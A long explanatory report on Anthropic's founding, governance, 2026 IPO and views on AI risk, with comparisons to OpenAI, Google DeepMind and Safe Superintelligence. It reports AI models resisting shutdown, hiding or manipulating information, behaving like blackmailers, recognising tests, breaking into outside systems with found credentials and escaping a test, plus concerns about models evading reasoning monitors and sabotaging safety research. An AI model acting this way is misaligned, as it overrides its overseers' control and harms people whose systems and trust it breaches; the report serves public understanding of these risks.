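# Anthropic as a safety-focused AI developer, and the charge that such developers are "doomers"

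## Background: the companies, the dispute and how Anthropic began

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. It builds and sells the Claude family of AI models. Former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded it in January 2021. This report calls Anthropic a "safety-focused developer" because it builds advanced AI and presents reducing its dangers as a central purpose, whether or not its conduct matches. Its leaders believe AI could do catastrophic harm, and they build some of the most capable AI models. Critics have attacked them both for warning about the technology and for developing it.

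### The models and who builds them

Claude is a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Further training enables such a program to hold a conversation, write software or carry out long tasks on a computer. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and which some of Anthropic's founders worked on, was a frontier model then but is far from one now. Much of the argument about safety concerns frontier models because people have had the least time to study their abilities.

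Building frontier models costs so much that only a handful of companies try. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a fight for dominance between Anthropic and OpenAI, with Google, SpaceX and startups in the United States and China also competing. Google's models come from its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. SpaceX owns xAI, the AI company Elon Musk started. Meta, which owns Facebook, also builds frontier models.

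The leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, are best known for open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers set during training. When a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model, and the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private and sells access, so it can refuse a customer or withdraw a model.

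### Existential risk, p(doom) and recursive self-improvement

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second half covers futures in which people survive but cannot recover, such as a worldwide dictatorship that AI makes impossible to overthrow. So someone can think extinction very unlikely and still think the existential risk from AI is high. The definition excludes many disasters that people reasonably fear. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals across a continent, for example, would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity would recover from it. People on every side of the debate use the two words interchangeably, so it helps to check which one a given claim is about.

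A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI leads to existential catastrophe. The notation comes from probability theory and makes the number look firmer than it is. The figure is a judgment, because there is no record of earlier civilizations building such machines from which to count how often it went wrong. People also tend not to say what time period they mean, or whether their estimate assumes that everyone carries on as now or allows for what governments might do. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a phrase that may well cover more than existential catastrophe. His 25% is not directly comparable with another person's 5% for extinction, because they are estimates of different things.

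Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces their more capable successors. Engineers use one model to write code and run experiments for the next, which is better at that work, so its own successor arrives sooner. Progress accelerates if the systems' research ability grows faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements, and otherwise slows. The worry is that testing and oversight run at human speed, so each generation would get less scrutiny than the one before, and the people checking a system would understand less about how it was made. A laboratory where AI writes most of the code has gone part of the way toward recursive self-improvement, and one where AI also picks the research questions and judges the results has gone much further.

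### Why a group left OpenAI

Dario Amodei trained in physics and biophysics, worked at Baidu and Google, and joined OpenAI in 2016. That year, he and several colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an early attempt to turn worries about AI accidents into research questions. At OpenAI he led a safety team, worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and became vice president of research. His sister Daniela Amodei was the company's vice president of safety and policy, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*, which reported that at least nine other OpenAI employees left to join them. Contrary Research, an investment firm's research site, says Dario Amodei left in December 2020 and 14 others eventually followed.

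Two other co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, come up often in disputes about the company. Kaplan, a theoretical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, is Anthropic's chief science officer. He is known for work on scaling laws, the finding that a language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly and predictably as its builders increase its size, training data and computing power. Clark ran Anthropic's policy work for years and is now its head of public benefit. Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board.

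Accounts of the break differ in emphasis. The Financial Times report *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021) traced it to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft's $1 billion investment, and to tension between research and commercial interests. The Amodeis had also clashed with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. A founder quoted by Contrary Research gave a more intellectual reason, saying that the people who left believed both that models would keep improving as developers added computing power and that developers don't tell models "what their values are just by pouring more compute into them".

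The founder's version is more flattering and dates from after the event, but the two accounts are compatible. People who think that scaling up AI models will make them more capable, but won't by itself make them behave well, have good reason to care who controls the money and the timetable. In both accounts, the group objected to how OpenAI was building powerful AI, not to building it at all.

The new company's first public statement supports this. Anthropic (2021) called itself "an AI safety and research company" and announced that it had raised $124 million for "computationally-intensive research". It wanted to build large-scale systems that were steerable (they do what their operators direct), interpretable (people can work out why they produce what they produce) and robust (they stay reliable in unfamiliar conditions). Dario Amodei said the goal was advances that would allow "more capable,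 general, and reliable AI systems", which the company would then deploy for people's benefit. He listed "capable" first, which doesn't quite fit the story later critics sometimes tell of a pure safety laboratory that drifted into commerce, although he did say that the company expected to concentrate on research in the immediate term. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the investment, joined by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

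### Who controls the company

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form in which directors must weigh profit against a stated purpose, whereas most companies exist mainly to benefit their owners. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator on October 26, the directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the purpose in its charter, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit.

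The word "balance" is loose enough to let the directors give up profit for safety, or to let them conclude that humanity's long-term benefit requires growing faster than OpenAI. The legal form also does not set Anthropic apart from its main rival, since OpenAI is a public benefit corporation too, as Ortutay points out.

The more unusual part is who chooses the directors. A body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single share of a special class, Class T. That share carries no claim on profits, but it gives the trustees the power to elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic describes them as financially disinterested, with expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, gives the membership in late October, when one of the five seats was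 empty:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

The founders control nearly everything else that stockholders decide. The seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds another single share, Class F, with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not pick. This share too carries no claim on profits, and issuing new stock cannot dilute it. Lichtenberg reports that the founders could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and keep this control, which lapses only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

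Members of the public can buy Class A shares, which together carry the remaining 49.9% of the votes, however many shares exist. In the filing, Anthropic tells these buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. The exception is when most of the founders cannot agree, in which case the votes attached to the Class F share follow the split among Class A holders. Business partners such as Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have the same economic rights as Class A shares but almost no votes.

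Founder control of this kind is common in the technology industry. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who counted 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 of them with more than one class of stock. Giving outsiders with no financial stake control of a majority of board seats is much rarer.

Investors in a safety-focused developer on the stock market might vote out managers who put safety ahead of returns. Together the two arrangements prevent that at Anthropic. But the trustees pick directors and do not run the company from day to day, so they can check the founders only through the board. Anthropic also needs investors' money, so it has to keep them interested whether or not they can vote. Ortutay reports that the company has already signed leases and other deals that oblige it to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure in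 the coming years.

### From $124 million to the stock market

On November 20, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had completed its initial public offering. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of that, more than 700 times what it had raised in 2021, and existing stockholders who sold shares received the rest. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of Class N shares at the same price.

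Some reports give a smaller figure, such as the $81.3 billion in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), because the banks managing the sale had not yet used their option to buy another 147 million shares. Even the smaller sum was a record, ahead of the roughly $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June.

The often-quoted $1.5 trillion is the value of the whole company at $83 a share, not money that investors paid. On November 19, the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50, which briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, and closed at $97.

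The seven corporate buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Google builds competing frontier models. Microsoft invested in OpenAI before the split of 2020. The other five design or make chips, and do well when AI companies buy more computing power. Anthropic also arranged in May 2026 to use an xAI data center. These companies compete, but they also own parts of one another and rent one another's machines, which complicates the picture of a careful developer racing against careless ones.

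People arguing about motive bring up the founders' own stakes. According to Lichtenberg, each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their holding.

### Two opposed criticisms

In September 2026, two months before the listing, Dario Amodei said that the AI industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. According to Ortutay, he warned that AI could otherwise, within months, be able to unleash a swarm of agents that might take over the internet. People could make two quite different complaints about that warning coming alongside the largest share sale in history.

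One criticism of Anthropic is that it exaggerates the danger of AI. These critics call its leaders "doomers", a mostly pejorative word for people who think AI catastrophe is likely. Milder critics think the leaders are sincere but wrong. Harsher ones say the company has a commercial motive. They argue that warning that a product might end the world makes it sound very powerful, and that frightened legislators may write rules that a trillion-dollar company can afford to follow but its smaller competitors can't.

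Other critics make the opposite complaint, that Anthropic adds to the danger. They think the risk is real, perhaps worse than the company admits, and that people who believe in it should not be building frontier models. They argue that each new Claude model gives rivals a reason to hurry, and that the company's reputation for caution draws talented, worried people into the AI race and makes it look respectable. Protesters who want a ban on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, have repeatedly targeted Anthropic along with the other frontier developers.

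Both camps of critics often point to Anthropic's financial interests and distrust what its leaders say, even though they disagree about AI's risks. Proof that Anthropic profits from talking about safety would not settle which camp is right, because warning about a real danger can also be good for business. The first complaint depends mostly on how large the risks are, and the second on what rivals would have done without Anthropic. Both could be partly true, since a company might overstate the chance of extinction while making nearer harms, such as automated hacking, more likely.

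Anthropic's main answer to the second camp is the participation argument, which holds that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better for careful developers to be among those who build it. This assumes that the technology would arrive at about the same time without Anthropic, and that a careful developer will stay careful once it has competitors and $900 billion of commitments to meet.

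## How Anthropic describes its mission and the risks of AI

Anthropic's reasons for building AI depend on its beliefs that AI will improve very quickly and that nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems safe. The company set out both beliefs in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a long strategy statement published about three months after ChatGPT came out. The founders wrote that they started the company because AI might change the world as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions did, perhaps within a decade, and they "aren't confident it will go well". They also admitted that almost everyone who has made such claims about their own work has been wrong, "often laughably so".

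### Why Anthropic expected rapid progress

The forecast came mostly from scaling laws. Anthropic reported that the computation used for the largest models had grown about tenfold a year. Some abilities that had looked like possible barriers in 2019, such as logical reasoning and handling images as well as text, had since proved achievable. Training a frontier model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so developers could spend much more.

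Anthropic gives its arithmetic in a footnote. GPT-3 took about 250 times more computation than GPT-2. Anthropic guessed that the best models of early 2023 had taken 50 times more than GPT-3, and it expected computation to grow about 1,000-fold over the following five years, or roughly fourfold each year. From this it drew the fairly modest conclusion that broadly human-level AI had a greater than 10% chance of arriving within a decade.

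In the main text, Anthropic went further and said it thought its whole picture of rapid progress was more likely right than wrong, though it acknowledged that working on AI might have biased it. Scaling laws alone can't justify raising the probability from 10% to above 50%, because they predict only a model's errors. Someone still has to judge what a model with few errors could do, a step Anthropic called "informed intuition".

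### Why making AI safe might be hard

According to the 2023 statement, "no one knows how to train very powerful AI systems" to reliably behave well, even in situations their makers did not foresee. Anthropic compared the difficulty to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can't spot a grandmaster's. Developers correct a model's behavior by judging what it does, so once a model's knowledge far exceeds theirs, they may reward work that only looks good.

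Anthropic called this the technical alignment problem. Alignment means getting an AI system's goals and behavior to match what people intend. The company thought misalignment could end in catastrophe if a system strategically pursued dangerous goals or made an innocent mistake when the stakes were very high.

The other danger Anthropic described was that rapid progress would upset employment, the economy and the balance of power between nations. It could also start races in which companies or governments deploy systems they have no good reason to trust. Anthropic did not think the models of 2023 posed "an imminent concern".

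### Three scenarios for how hard safety will be

The company did not claim to know how difficult alignment would be. It described three scenarios along a range from very easy to impossible, and said what it would do in each.

In the optimistic scenario, existing safety methods are already largely sufficient. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. Another is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, in which a model criticizes and rewrites its answers according to written principles. The main dangers would be deliberate misuse, automation and shifts in international power. Anthropic's safety work would matter less, and the company might put more effort into helping policymakers.

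In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. Anthropic would look for the dangers, develop safe training methods and spread those methods to other developers. It expected its work to make the most difference in this scenario.

In the pessimistic scenario, people cannot control a system broadly more capable than themselves, "and so we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". Anthropic's job would be to collect evidence that safety techniques don't work and to raise the alarm, so that governments and other institutions could stop the technology. If controlling such a system were only nearly impossible, the company suggested halting AI progress while researchers worked on safety.

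The scenarios are hard to tell apart. A model might pass every test because it is safe, or because it recognizes tests and behaves well during them, so the worst case could look like the best one until very powerful systems exist. Anthropic's main hope for distinguishing them was mechanistic interpretability, which means working out from a model's internal calculations how it produces its answers. The company said it should always act as though the pessimistic scenario might be true until it had sufficient evidence otherwise.

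That is a demanding standard on paper, but Anthropic put no probabilities on the scenarios and did not say which findings would make it sound the alarm, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it is keeping its word. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on a forum for the effective altruism movement, makes this complaint. According to the post, Anthropic's leaders have since expressed strong optimism that AI can be controlled, and have never explained how they would decide to stop building larger models.

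### Amodei's essays

Dario Amodei has written hopeful essays as well as warnings. In "Machines of Loving Grace", published in October 2024, he imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI system more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and asked what it could achieve if things went well. He guessed that it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five or ten.

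He also said he usually talks about danger because he thought market forces would deliver most of the benefits anyway, while people's choices could still change the risks. He added that an AI company that dwells on the benefits sounds like a propagandist. His optimism affects how he thinks about risk. If AI could cure most diseases within a decade, delaying it would lead to more deaths, so a person who believes the hopeful essay has a reason to resist a long pause.

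In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei described humanity as entering a rite of passage that he believed it could survive. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his fear that "humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" without the maturity to use it. Semafor reports that he thought AI this powerful could be two years away and that disaster was plausible but not inevitable.

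Amodei also told his readers to avoid "doomerism". He meant both the belief that doom is inevitable, which he called "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He was partly distancing himself from an older argument that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to seek power, so a superintelligent AI will probably seize it. Amodei replied that this assumes a machine obsessively pursuing one narrow goal, whereas real models are stranger and less consistent, though he thought their unpredictability was dangerous enough by itself. Defenders of the older argument object that they infer this single-mindedness rather than assume it, because training that rewards success should favor systems that pursue their goals relentlessly.

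By June 2026, Amodei was writing about what governments should do. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* whom two hobbits struggle to rouse while an army cuts down his forest. He wrote that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now did most of the programming at the leading AI companies. He argued that serious risks had already arrived, and called for binding tests of frontier models, like those the Federal Aviation Administration uses to certify aircraft. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic published two policy frameworks alongside the essay, one on regulating frontier AI and one on job losses.

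The same month, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic published a post on recursive self-improvement. According to Fortune (2026), they reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. They did not think full recursive self-improvement had arrived, but said it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". The eightfold figure doesn't show that research was moving eight times faster, since much of the additional code may be routine.

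### Four kinds of danger

Anthropic and Amodei often discuss several dangers in the same breath, although they have different causes and need different remedies.

Misalignment is the risk that an AI system does something its makers did not want, up to seizing power, even if no person intends harm. The remedies are mostly technical, such as better training, better tests and ways of seeing what a model is doing.

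Misuse means a person deliberately using AI to cause harm. Amodei worries most about biological weapons, because AI could give one angry individual knowledge that only trained specialists have had until now. Making AI follow instructions perfectly, which is alignment in the narrow sense, would not remove this danger and could make it worse. Developers try to limit it by blocking dangerous requests and watching for suspicious customers.

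Concentration of power is a slower danger. Amodei fears that autocratic governments could use AI to watch and repress whole populations. In the January essay he also named AI companies as a possible threat, and conceded that this was awkward for the head of an AI company to say. Fortune (2026) also quotes his warning about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", and connects it to the founders' pledge to give away most of their wealth.

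AI could cause job losses even if every system worked as intended and nobody abused it. In 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The Decoder reports that Anthropic said it was prepared to put significant funding behind its framework on job losses.

Reducing one of these dangers can increase another. Publishing a model's weights spreads power more widely but lets attackers remove the safeguards. Amodei wants democracies to move fast enough to stay ahead of autocracies, which leaves less time to work on alignment.

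### What the 10 to 25% covers

*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) gives Amodei's p(doom) as 10 to 25% and explains it as the probability that AI "destroys humanity". Amodei described a broader outcome in an October 2023 interview on the podcast *The Logan Bartlett Show*, where he gave 10 to 25% as the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization. His estimate combined the possibilities that the model itself goes wrong, that people or governments misuse it, that it sets off conflict between them, or that society can't handle the change.

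The estimate therefore covers more than extinction, for which he gave no separate figure. It would include a war that killed a large share of humanity, even if the survivors eventually rebuilt. That makes the estimate broader than p(doom) as people usually define it, since existential catastrophe requires a permanent loss. He expected things to go very well in the remaining 75 to 90% of cases.

City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as saying that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought current models posed little risk but worried about the superintelligence that recursive self-improvement might produce.

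Hubinger's estimate is more pessimistic than the low end of Amodei's range, though the numbers are close, because it covers only the death of everyone within the next ten years. He must put the chance of any civilization-scale disaster higher. Neither man derived his number from a model that others could check, so the estimates are better evidence of how worried Anthropic's staff are than of how dangerous AI is.

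### What Anthropic told investors

A company selling shares to the American public must tell buyers what could go wrong. Its lawyers have good reason to list everything, because investors will find it hard to sue over a loss the company warned them about. A long list of risks is therefore weak evidence of sincerity.

The risk section of Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus is unusually long. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts it at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing.

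The sentence in Anthropic's SEC filing that made headlines is more guarded than the headlines. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) prints it in full. In it, Anthropic writes that "[c]oncerns have been raised both within our organization" and by outsiders that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people build and run it without appropriate safeguards. Anthropic does not quite say that it shares these concerns.

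The condition about safeguards also makes the danger sound more manageable than it did in 2023, when Anthropic said nobody knew how to make very powerful systems reliably safe. Elsewhere in the prospectus, Anthropic admits that its existing safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have already bypassed them.

Anthropic is more direct about what its models have done. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), a Reuters report on a September version of the prospectus, lists attempts by the models to "resist shutdown" and to hide or manipulate information, as well as behavior "resembling blackmail". Mills adds that four Anthropic models got into other organizations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, gathered more credentials, changed settings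 and opened an individual's personal information.

Anthropic said it found no evidence that these models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. If that is right, the break-ins were closer to what the company in 2023 called innocent mistakes than to a system deliberately working against its developers. But the company was judging its own models, and it told investors that they can sometimes recognize its tests, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

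Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. Insurers can pay for ordinary disasters because most of their customers are not hit at once, but an AI failure could hit a great many of them together. Losses beyond what insurers could pay would fall first on Anthropic and its shareholders, and then, if the company went bankrupt, on the victims. The warning concerns a disaster well short of extinction, since it assumes that people would survive to claim compensation.

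According to Nolan, the most unusual passage concerns models that help make their successors. Anthropic says its models write more and more of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". A misaligned model doing that work could damage the research, or introduce weaknesses into the company's systems and the training of later models. The next model could then inherit a fault that its predecessor had also made harder to find. Ortutay quotes a further warning that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

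### Does the prospectus play the danger down?

In January Amodei wrote about AI as a test of the human species. In its prospectus, Anthropic says the same possibilities "could adversely affect our business". In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026), a business school dean, objects that the company presents catastrophe, unemployment and rogue systems as risks to itself and doesn't count the harm its products could do to everyone else. A prospectus is partly meant to describe risks to the company, but Chakravorti argues that a public benefit corporation should also publish a document about risks to the public.

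Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objects instead that Anthropic understates both the danger and what it would sacrifice for safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He attributes this to Anthropic wanting credit for a grand mission while sounding "as much as possible like a normal company".

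Mowshowitz is right about the headline sentence, which clearly contrasts with Hubinger's "could kill all humans". Mills nevertheless calls the prospectus "an unusually candid warning". She is comparing it with what other companies tell investors, while Mowshowitz is comparing it with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere, so both can be right. Legal caution could also explain the wording, since Chakravorti notes that Anthropic expects opponents to use its public statements about AI risk against it in court.

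Anthropic's statements about its spending fit Mowshowitz's reading better. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive", told investors that the returns on it were unclear, and did not disclose how much it spends. Earlier in September, the company had said that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week in July. That figure leaves out salaries, and some safety research needs little computing power, but 6% is a small share for a company that describes safety as central to its purpose.

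Mowshowitz's most serious point is about recursive self-improvement. As he reads the prospectus, Anthropic makes it the core of its business plan and tells investors that the company will lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, Anthropic is asking the public to finance the same process that Hubinger thinks could lead to human extinction. Anthropic would answer with the participation argument.

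### What has changed since 2023

Anthropic still expects AI to transform the world soon, doubts that anyone can reliably control very capable systems, and thinks the benefits could be enormous. The founders wrote in their letter to investors, which Ortutay quotes, that they started the company "to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". That aim is consistent with the 2023 statement.

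The timetable has become much shorter. In 2023 the company spoke of the coming decade, in January 2026 Amodei spoke of two years, and in his September warning about a swarm of agents he spoke of six to 12 months. In 2023 the company only briefly mentioned that AI might speed up AI research, but this idea is now central to both the warnings and the company's work.

Anthropic has also stopped describing current systems as no imminent concern. In a statement to investors quoted by ABC News, it said its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons.

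The company's view of AI races has also changed. In 2023 it described competition between companies or nations mainly as a cause of disaster. Amodei now also wants democracies to win a race against autocracies, using measures such as limits on exports of advanced chips to China. These views are consistent, since losing to a dictatorship and winning with an unsafe AI system would both be bad, but anyone who thinks their side must win is less free to stop development.

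The pessimistic scenario has lost the most prominence. Amodei's rejection of inevitable doom doesn't rule out that scenario, because the 2023 version allowed that people could avoid catastrophe by not building the technology. But in his recent essays he writes about getting through the transition safely and gives little space to the possibility that safety is unsolvable. Anthropic has told investors that its models are getting better at hiding their objectives and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline. By the standard Anthropic set in 2023, that is a reason to keep taking the pessimistic scenario seriously.

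## How other AI developers describe their missions, and what "safety-focused" means

According to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), Anthropic has presented itself since its founding as more careful than its main competitors. Its rivals also publish missions and warnings, some of which are hard to tell apart from Anthropic's. Whether Anthropic is unusual depends on what people mean by "safety-focused".

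### Purpose, constraints and behavior

"Safety-focused" can describe a company's stated purpose, the constraints it has accepted (such as a policy on when to hold back a model), or how its products behave when people use them. A company can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Purpose is the easiest to claim, since writing a mission statement takes almost no effort. But the statement does influence who applies for jobs, and it gives critics something to quote back at the company.

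Constraints demand more of a company than mission statements do, but their strength depends on who can remove them. A company can rewrite its own policy at any time, whereas only legislators can repeal a law. Companies with different reputations can also accept the same constraint. For example, Huamani reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, access badges and company laptops.

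Neither a company's mission nor its sincerity about safety guarantees that its products behave well. Airlines exist to sell seats, but regulators constrain them tightly and their planes rarely crash. An AI company could sincerely worry about danger and still sell models that misbehave, because nobody knows how to train them reliably. The break-ins by Anthropic's models during cybersecurity tests therefore don't show that the company is insincere about safety.

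### OpenAI

OpenAI began with the fear that Anthropic is now known for. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That December he, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others launched OpenAI as a nonprofit, so that the need to make money would not determine how they developed AI. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried about a race that left no time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI means AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks.

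Altman's later account of OpenAI's purpose, in *Our principles* (2026), is more optimistic. He still says the mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The dangers he names include new pathogens, cyberattacks and control of superintelligence by a few companies. He mentions "catastrophic harm" but not extinction. He proposes giving as many people as possible access to AI, strengthening society's defenses, continuing to work on alignment, and releasing models in steps so that people can adapt to each one, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment.

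The new principles contain no promise to help a rival that is ahead, but Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that under the fifth principle, adaptability, OpenAI reserves the right to change course. OpenAI is honest to say so, but this reservation makes the principles a weak constraint.

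OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* defines safety as "enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones". On this view, safety work is meant to bring the benefits of AI to people, so a long delay could count as a failure, though someone who thinks mostly about extinction might call the same delay prudent.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, sounds much more worried than Altman does in the principles. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expected some AI agents to pursue their own objectives by bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing people. He also feared engineered pathogens and an extreme concentration of power.

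Part of Pachocki's concern was that OpenAI's main way of checking on its models, reading the reasoning they write out before they answer, is getting less reliable. The company tries not to reward or punish that reasoning during training, so that the models have no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki reported that newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down, and are getting better at manipulating what they do write. He wanted governments, auditors or international bodies to enforce minimum safety standards, and hoped companies would slow down voluntarily until those existed.

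In the same essay, Pachocki said OpenAI was directing its research toward recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He added that he did not think greatly accelerating such research was the right collective choice. His reasoning is close to the participation argument made by Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI.

OpenAI's conduct supports both its critics and its defenders. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reports that the company broke up a team responsible for keeping its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". OpenAI said the team's members had moved to other roles, so the work may have continued elsewhere. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI praised OpenAI's ideas on auditing and incident reporting, but also pointed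 to its executives' involvement in Leading the Future, a political group that lobbies for policies the AI industry favors.

OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A pause gives rivals time to gain ground, so it is better evidence of caution than an essay. OpenAI's reputation for moving faster comes largely from ChatGPT, which set off the commercial race in 2022. By late 2026, its stated worries and some of its commitments looked much like Anthropic's.

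### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Finding humour in AI* gives the company's mission as "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". In this wording, benefiting humanity is the purpose, and responsibility describes how the company intends to achieve it. Anthropic's emphasis is different, though in practice the two could lead to the same decisions.

In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) name four dangers: misuse, misalignment, accidents and structural risks. Structural risks arise when people, companies or AI systems interact badly, even though no single system is at fault. They illustrate misalignment with an AI system that is asked to book movie tickets and does so in a way the person never wanted, by hacking the ticketing system and taking seats that other people have already paid for.

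For misuse, Dragan and colleagues propose restricting access to dangerous capabilities and protecting model weights from theft. For misalignment, they want AI systems to help people judge answers that are too difficult to check alone, for example by debating each other. They also propose having one AI system monitor another and flag suspicious actions. The post does not mention extinction. The longer paper behind it concerns harms, including existential risks, that are big enough to "significantly harm humanity", a phrase quoted in Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025).

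Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes several constraints the company has accepted. One internal council reviews projects against Google's AI principles, and another looks at extreme risks from AGI. A published framework covers severe risks from frontier models. The company's own executives and scientists lead both councils, so neither gives an outsider the power to stop a release.

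Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed an American-led body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). It would resemble FINRA, the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision.

### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence has the narrowest mission of any of these companies. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and said they would build nothing else before it. They also said their business model would protect safety and progress from short-term commercial pressure. Sutskever told Bloomberg that he meant safety as in nuclear safety, not the moderation of offensive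 content.

The plan has an advantage because a company with no customers has no product deadlines and doesn't give rivals a new model to match every few months. If careful people become careless because of competition, staying out of the market should help.

But the founders also said they would advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". Their announcement did not name particular dangers or mention extinction. It said the company would solve the technical problem itself, but did not explain how anyone would know that safety was ahead, what test a system would have to pass, or who outside the company would check. The company also took billions of dollars from investors, who presumably expect a return.

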